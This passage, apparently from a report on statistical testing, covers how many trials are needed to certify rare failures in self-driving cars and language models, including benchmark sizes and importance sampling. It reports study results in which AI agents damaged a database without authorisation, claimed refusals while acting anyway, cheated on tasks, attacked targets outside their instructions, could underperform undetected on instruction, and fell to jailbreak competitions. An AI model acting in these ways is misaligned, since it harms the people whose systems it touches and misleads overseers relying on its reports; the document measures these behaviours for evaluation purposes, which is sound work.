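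A better criticism, made in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), is that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all calculated the miles needed to show an improvement with a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This makes little difference for a 20% improvement, where the test would include about 100 deaths. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that even a car with no deaths would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for a test that allows two deaths. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would pass that test 87% of the time.

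### What the driverless record can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, with trained drivers ready to take over. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding more than four million a week.

When the report came out, Paddock said in a company statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles wouldn't be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. This was too pessimistic for injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. Detecting an 80% reduction takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% reduction.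 Injury crashes are also more common than the national average on the city streets where Waymo operates.

Much of the analysis comes from Waymo itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has done its own. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo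 because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's own figures through June 2026 cover more than five times that distance. The counts below follow from the reductions it publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
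| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. Even for serious crashes, which have the smallest count, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8 given the three observed, so the reduction is at least 87% if the human figure is right. Results for single cities can be much weaker. In an earlier update, Waymo reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A driver no safer than average would have had a 30% chance of having none.

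Waymo's driving record is too short to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. A single death would raise it to 1.7. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and it acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

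Very minor crashes are common, but they are also hard to compare between self-driving cars and human drivers. In 41% of the collisions in Waymo's figures, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Companies had to report such contacts, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. More self-driving miles won't fix this, because the missing data are about human drivers' crashes.

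The injury results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison excludes freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). None of the cities has much snow. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

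The record also combines many versions of the software. At four million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles with one version. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful. A claim that isn't justified when every past mile counts in full can't be justified by counting some of those miles for less. Strigini and colleagues have since used a conservative form of Bayesian reasoning to study how much a driving record adds to prior evidence of safety.

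### Minor crashes as a substitute for deaths

A common reply to Kalra and Paddock is that nobody has to wait for deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common and have similar causes. If m is the rate of injuries and r is the share of them that are fatal, the death rate is

d = m · r.

An 80% fall in m reduces deaths by 80% only if r stays the same, and the driverless record shows that such ratios can change. About 5.7% of injury crashes among human drivers in Waymo's comparison caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 1.6% for Waymo's cars. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, there would have been about ten instead of about three. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes through 2024, while Waymo's figures through June 2026 show 90% fewer injury crashes. The periods and methods differ, but the first figure would have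 been a poor guide to the second.

The ratio changed partly because the mix of crashes did. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. An estimate based on minor crashes would therefore have understated the improvement in serious ones. It would overstate the improvement for a car that avoided most low-speed bumps but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian at high speed.

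Checking the ratio takes as many miles as counting deaths. To show that at most a share r of injuries are fatal, a tester needs about 3/r injuries without a death. At m injuries per mile, collecting them takes

(3/r) / m = 3/(m · r) = 3/d miles,

which is the rule of three for deaths. Minor events therefore save miles only if the tester has some other reason to believe that the ratio isn't too high.

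The required assumption can be fairly weak, though. A car with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers also has fewer deaths unless its injuries are at least five times as likely to be fatal. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes leaves a larger margin, since those crashes would have to be about 19 times as deadly as human drivers' serious crashes to offset the reduction. Such large differences seem unlikely, because speed and force largely determine how badly a crash hurts people, whoever is driving. The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths on these streets, although it is too short to certify that they do.

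For this inference to hold, severe events must arise in the same way as minor ones, and records of minor events must be equally complete for both groups. The first condition fails when a system has a rare fault that causes severe events without also causing minor ones. Teoh and colleagues recall that a driverless car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by a collision with another vehicle. A count of minor collisions would not have predicted this. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of human drivers' fatal crashes in one Arizona city, and the software avoided most of them. But those reconstructions include no crashes of a kind that only a machine would cause.

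The inference is less trustworthy for software in general than for car crashes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can overload a mechanical part and predict how it will behave under normal stress, because a slightly larger load usually has a slightly larger effect. Software failures tend to come from specific combinations of inputs, with no scale of stress that connects small failures to large ones. If the bank's agent makes fewer spelling mistakes in its payment references, that is little evidence that it sends less money to the wrong account. Near misses, such as wrong account numbers caught by a later check, would be more relevant, because each would have become a misdirected payment if the check had failed. The bank would still need to know how often the check fails, and that rate could be higher for the errors the agent is most prone to make.

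## What published AI safety tests are large enough to show

Most public safety tests of language models contain a few hundred to a few thousand prompts. The tester gives the model each prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, and a person or another program judges whether the answer is harmful. Each prompt is a trial, and each harmful answer is a failure. Kaur audited eight widely used sets of prompts, called suites, to find which failure rates they are large enough to rule out.

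### Eight test suites

The table covers five of the suites. The last three columns give the chance that a model with the stated failure rate completes the suite without a failure.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after no failures | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73% | 97% |
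| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67% | 96% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |

For common harms, the table supports Kaur, who disagrees with some critics' conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Seven of the eight suites have more than the 299 prompts needed to certify a failure rate below 1%. A model that answers one prompt in 100 harmfully would complete AdvBench without a failure only about once in 200 attempts.

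The same suites are far too small to rule out rare harms. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of completing StrongREJECT without a failure. Even with no failures on the largest suite, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1,400 times one in a million.

Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit is about size and doesn't rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites don't count harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur included them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

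The suites are less likely to detect an improvement. The chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench.

The bounds also apply only to prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and real attackers' prompts might be much closer to the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts that could be used to check this.

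### How much evidence a failure-free record provides

Kaur measures evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which compares two candidate models, as Wald's test does. The ratio is the probability of a result for the worse model divided by its probability for the better one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Suppose the worse model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the better one on one in 2,000. The chance of no failures in 520 prompts is 59.4% for the worse model and 77.1% for the better one, so the ratio is

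(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77.

After running the whole suite, a tester who started with even odds would lower the probability of the worse model from 50% to about 44% (0.77/1.77).

If the model fails on one of the 520 prompts, the ratio is 1.54, about twice as high as with no failures, because the worse model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. This raises the probability that this is the worse model to 61%. At these rates, one failure is therefore stronger evidence than no failures.

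At higher rates, the order reverses. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models, always starting from 50%.

| Failure rates of the two models | Probability of the worse model after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
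| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

The two results carry equal weight at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. If the worse model's rate is p and the better one's is half that, a failure-free record changes the natural logarithm of the odds by about −np/2, and a record with one failure changes it by about ln 2 − np/2. These are equal in size and opposite in direction when

np = ln 2, so p ≈ 0.693/520 ≈ 0.00133,

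or about one in 750. A larger suite lowers the crossing rate in proportion. With 100,000 prompts, it is about one in 144,000.

In Kaur's main example of a strong failure-free record, the worse model has a failure rate of 1%, and the record carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. However, both results favour the better model, as the first row of the table shows, because the worse model would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average. A failure-free record outweighs a single failure that favours the worse model only when the worse model's rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375.

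The method also gives the test size needed for a chosen amount of evidence. To reduce the odds that the tested model is the worse one tenfold, a tester needs 458 failure-free prompts if the worse model fails once in 100, and about 46,000 if it fails once in 10,000. Kaur assumes that no practical test exceeds 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a failure-free record can't halve the odds if the worse model fails less than about once in 72,000 prompts. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

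### What counts as one trial

The number of prompts can overstate the amount of evidence, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones.

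Kaur found a related problem in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so a reader can't calculate how often a user would receive one. In nine such documents that developers published from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials.

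Bowyer and colleagues (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

Running each task only once can also miss failures that occur in only some runs. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models access to a simulated company database and compared its contents before and after each run. One task involved a change that needed a board's approval, so the model should have stopped and waited. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did unauthorised damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the failure 84% of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

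No model damaged the database in every run of any task. Khurdi concludes that tests before deployment can't certify agents, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong. Running each of the 20 tasks 18 times would take only 360 runs per model and would probably expose a failure as common as this one. Failures that occur once in a million runs are much harder to find, and the experiment has little bearing on them because Khurdi designed the tasks so that models would fail fairly often.

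The experiment also shows that the scoring method affects the result. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B's messages stated that it had refused the unauthorised change, but it made the change anyway. A tester who read only the messages would have scored those runs as safe.

Many tests use another AI model as the judge. In Mouzouni (2026), *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, a judge that looked at each answer once approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones. If a judge misses a share s of all failures, a record in which it finds none puts the true rate below only about

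3 / (n(1 − s)).

For 520 prompts, the bound rises from 0.57% to about 0.9% if the judge misses 38% of failures, and to almost 10% if it misses 94%. Mouzouni's judges mostly checked answers to questions with an answer key, so their error rates may not apply to judging harmful content. A tester would have to measure the judge's error rate on the kind of failure being tested.

### Showing that a model can or cannot do something dangerous

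Developers also test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. In these tests, the evaluator counts successes, and one reproduced success is enough to show that the model can do the task. The success needs to be reproduced because the first one might be a scoring error. If the chance of a false positive is 1%, Kaur's likelihood ratio for a reproduced success is 100, however rarely the model succeeds.

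A limited number of successes is enough to show that a model meets one version of OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. According to OpenAI, the model must develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, so a single success isn't enough. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong prompt or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists as a basic limitation that such tests cannot set upper limits on capabilities. A model might also fail on purpose. GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI instructed it to, although this doesn't show that it would do so uninstructed.

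An evaluator can still make a narrower claim, that the model succeeds less often than some threshold under a stated procedure. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat claims that a model lacks a capability as claims of this kind. They applied their method to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds implied by the policy claims that accompanied them.

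Suppose an evaluator runs 50 trials, sees no successes, and claims that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would still have a 61% chance of no successes in 50 trials. The model may well lack the capability, but 50 trials are too few to support the claim at 95% confidence. That would take at least 299 trials, even with no successes.

A failure-free record is more convincing when a similar model has already failed the same test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biosecurity assessment that included requests for help with evading screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

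The early variant was what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Because it failed most of the time, even a short run without failures after the update is strong evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour on these requests. The evidence is weaker for other requests, because OpenAI made the update after learning the model's results on this test.

### Rates near 1% in current tests

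Developers now often run enough trials to measure rates near 1%, and sometimes much lower ones. In the simulated hacking exercises described earlier, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs when its instructions ruled this out, which gives an upper bound of about 1.3%. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, 34 runs were flagged, so the upper bound is about one in 1,200. Certifying a rate of one in a million would require 55 times as many tasks as that replay, with no flags at all.

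Percentages are harder to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The upper bound on the true rate would be 5.8% if OpenAI ran 50 trials and 0.06% if it ran 5,000. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

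Outside testers publish similar rates. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). That is enough to distinguish Astra's 0.8% from Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, but not to measure a low rate precisely. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

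As with the bank's 20 countries, the average can hide a high rate in one scenario. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average exactly 0.8%.

Agents can cheat far more often when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested only agents without cheating neighbours would badly underestimate the rate in a group where cheating had started.

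Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant ranked model to 11.4% against the least resistant. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March that an earlier competition, with 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks, produced successful attacks against every model.

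The November competition averaged about 219,000 messages per model, more than twice the limit that Kaur considers practical. But participants learn from each reply and adjust their next message, so Kaur would count a participant's whole campaign as one trial. Attackers succeeded with 2.8% of messages, but 26% of participants succeeded at least once. Each model faced at most 4,508 independent campaigns. If none had succeeded against a particular model, the rule of three would at best put the campaign success rate below about one in 1,500.

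## Experiments in estimating rare failures with fewer samples

A test of 100,000 trials, the most that Kaur considers practical, can at best show that a failure rate is below about one in 33,000. To measure lower rates, researchers have to learn more from each trial. They either steer the test towards failures and correct the estimate afterwards, or extrapolate from the trials that came closest to failing.

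In 2018, Uesato and colleagues searched for rare failures of trained agents, including a simulated driver. They used weaker versions of an agent, which failed more often, to learn which situations were dangerous, and then tested the final agent mainly in those situations. Several groups have since adapted the idea to language models.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and weights the results to compensate. As before, let P(x) be the probability of order x in use, and let Q(x) be its probability in the altered test. Let f(x) be 1 if the agent misdirects the payment and 0 otherwise. After n trials, the estimated failure rate is

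(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

In an earlier example, one order in 10,000 concerned a supplier who had recently changed banks. The agent misdirected one in 100 of these and made no other errors, so its failure rate was one in a million. Suppose the bank runs 20,000 trials and picks such orders half the time, which makes them 5,000 times as common as in use. The agent will misdirect about 100 of the 10,000, and the estimate is

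100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1/1,000,000.

With 100 failures, this is about as precise as an ordinary test of 100 million orders.

The bank needs fewer trials because it knows which orders the agent can fail on. Suppose the agent also misdirects a tenth of payments for invoices that show two account numbers, and one order in 100,000 has such an invoice. The true failure rate is then two in a million. If the altered test never includes these invoices, the estimate stays near one in a million however many trials the bank runs, and its small standard error still makes it look precise. The formula is valid only if Q(x) is above zero for every order on which the agent can fail.

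Meeting that condition may not help much. Suppose the other half of the test is ordinary orders, with two-number invoices at their usual frequency. These 10,000 orders have only about a 1% chance of producing a failure of the new kind. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 1%, one failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such tests equals the true rate, but a bank that runs one test will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

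### Harmful answers that appear only on repetition

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the randomness in a language model's answers to estimate how often it answers a given request harmfully, which is q(x) in the formula for the failure rate. They first measured this by brute force, sending 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five open models. The requests contained no tricks for getting around safety training. For each request, they sampled 10,000 random answers, plus one in which the model always chose the most probable next word. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

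| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers per request.

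The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because one flagged answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so errors probably don't explain most of the 74%, but they could still affect the results for the rarest cases.

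To avoid taking 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues sampled from a less safe version of each model. They made this version by changing the model's internal activity as it wrote, so that it refused less often. Both versions assign a known probability to every possible answer, so the researchers could calculate the weight P/Q exactly. A stronger change produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven and the estimate noisier, so they kept the sampler close to the original. One way they did this was to mix the original's word choices into the sampler, which also keeps Q above zero.

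The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

However, the comparison left out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it doesn't test how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request, the estimate was 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. Even a correct estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when users phrase the request differently.

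The saving also depends on the task. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested Angell and colleagues' method on a small story-writing model that continued one opening with a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate was 35% too high. The estimates also varied more from run to run than estimates from ordinary sampling would have, so the method appears to have saved no samples here.

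Liu and colleagues also showed what happens when a sampler misses a kind of failure. They set up the method for a strict definition of toxicity, and its estimate was within about 3% of the reference. They then reused the same samples with a broader definition and got an estimate of 1.2 in 10,000, compared with a reference of 2.9 in 10,000, because the sampler had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. A tester with an incomplete list of harms would make the same error and have no reference to reveal it.

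### Forecasting the worst request

A model that is safe on 1,000 test requests may later receive one that it handles much worse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst request in a larger set would be. For each request they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Even when the model behaves well in every sampled answer, this probability can distinguish a request that triggers the behaviour once in a thousand tries from one that triggers it once in a billion.

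The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest-scoring requests, the share S(ψ) of requests that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends it to estimate the score that only one request in n should exceed.

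This means the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^(−4.5) for the worst in 10,000 requests and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. In most of the tests, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their misuse settings, including smaller tests, 72% were that close.

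Forecasts for the misuse settings were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated the worst misuse request 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, rather than only the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Those forecasts were too low 24% of the time for single questions and about 21% for groups of questions. None of these forecasts could serve as a 95% upper bound, because such a bound may be too low at most 5% of the time.

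The method also assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies would violate this assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't test that case. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of requests, while popular models receive billions a day.

Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of harmful answers in general, rather than of a single harmful sentence. From about 2,300 requests, they accurately predicted the worst risk among 5,400 others. But all the requests were rewordings of 309 originals, split at random between the two sets, so most of the 5,400 had close variants among the 2,300.

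### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting requires a score that shows how close each trial came to failing, but the tester doesn't need to know in advance which orders are risky. For the payment agent, the score could be how much more likely the agent was to choose the right account than the next most likely one.

The tester runs 1,000 ordinary orders and keeps the 100 with the narrowest margins. Small random changes to these produce 1,000 new orders, and the tester rejects any change that makes the margin wider than the cutoff. The changes also have to respect how common each kind of order is in use. The tester then keeps the narrowest 100 of the new group, and so on. If a tenth of the sixth group are failures, the estimate is

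P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | level 5) = (1/10)⁶,

or one in a million. The tester never has to observe a one-in-a-million event directly, because each step measures a probability of one in ten.

This takes 6,000 trials. If the orders in each group were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate, and ordinary sampling would need almost 19 million orders to match that precision. In practice, the changed orders resemble the ones they came from, so the reduction in trials is smaller. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that this method needs roughly 100,000 samples to measure a probability of one in 100,000, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling.

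The method works badly if failures occur without near misses. Suppose the agent is completely confident about an ordinary invoice and equally confident, but wrong, about one with an unusual layout. Selecting orders with narrow margins then makes the test less likely to include the failure. Littlewood and Strigini's point that software has no scale of stress applies here too.

A good score can be hard to find, so Wang and colleagues learn one from labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour. They tested this on attempts to trick a language model into breaking its rules, using groups of users in which at least one in 1,000 was an attacker. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the experiment can't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%.

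Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it limits only overestimates. Under their assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true probability. An estimate of one in 100,000 therefore implies, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at least one in two million. The bank would need an upper limit on the failure rate to certify the system, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

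Liu and colleagues adapted splitting to language models. Their program pauses at regular points, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, and makes more copies of the ones that seem likelier to fail. The copies share the original's weight, so ten copies of an answer with a weight of 1/1,000 get 1/10,000 each. Every word still comes from the original model, so the samples remain usable when the definition of failure changes. Under the broader definition of toxicity, several versions of this method were off by only 1% or 2%, compared with 58% too low for the reused importance sampling estimate.

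The savings were modest, however. In the story-writing test, the best highlighted version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its estimate was close to the reference when averaged over 40 runs, but the standard deviation of a single run was 1.6 times the probability being estimated. When the program grouped the unfinished stories at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story. The theory still guarantees an unbiased estimate in that case, as in the bank's test with the two-number invoices.

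### Rates down to one in a billion

Researchers have checked estimates of much lower rates, but only on very small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied models with one, two or four layers. They fed each model random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or Python code, and examined how often it would predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The models were fast enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, which Wu and Hilton did to find the true probabilities. They then tested each estimation method on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing it computation equivalent to 65,536 model runs.

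The most accurate methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the rare token. They did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. But for the rarest tokens, the search often found no such input, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton describe a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, which makes it practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to work out by treating the scrambled outputs as random.

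An estimate of zero is a serious error in a safety test, and the scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used gives it an infinite penalty. To get finite scores, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't normally have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a rule that avoids this. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

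∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p,

with a further weight that makes penalties comparable between common and rare events. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With a negligible ε and α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low get the same penalty. With α = 2, the low estimate gets a penalty almost five times as large.

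Parulekar and Liu also designed a multilevel splitting method that varies a model's internal activity instead of its input text. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and tokens. With α = 1.5, it scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for best on the two-layer model. With α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A regulator who mainly fears underestimates and a developer who wants to avoid false alarms could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

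Even in these small models, the estimates for individual tokens were often far off. The spread of the errors ranged from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten), depending on the method and the kind of text. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Their method samples from an approximate distribution of internal activity, and some of the states it samples may not correspond to any possible text.

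### Simulated driving

Developers of self-driving cars use similar methods in simulators, where crashes do no damage. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests such systems, describes a method that estimates how common different situations are from real traffic, then uses multilevel splitting to estimate how often the car fails. Practitioners told the reviewers they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a situation has many features that can vary.

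Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck's driving software. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, which measures that vehicle's position with random errors. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, which puts its failure rate in this situation below about 0.15%. A simple driving model from academic research crashed in 40% of runs.

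They then trained two programs to choose sensor errors that would cause a crash, using 1,000 runs for each. In 300 further runs, one program caused a collision in 94.6% of runs, but all its collisions followed a similar pattern and required very improbable sensor errors. The other caused only nine collisions, but these were more varied and involved much more probable errors. The researchers judged that in four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, and that in the other five, its planning software was at fault.

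Neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is a failure rate, because Warner and colleagues didn't weight the collisions by how likely the sensor errors were. Weighting them would give a rate only for this manoeuvre and for their assumed sensor errors, which they set at the largest a safety specification would allow. Some other studies report failure rates from simulation, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises several for offering no evidence that those rates match those on the road.

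### Why these estimates are not certificates

To check whether a method that uses fewer samples works at a given failure rate, researchers have to measure that rate with ordinary trials at least once. The number of ordinary trials they could run therefore limits the lowest rates they have checked.

| Work | System | Lowest rates checked | Ordinary trials used as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Open language models | about 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per request |
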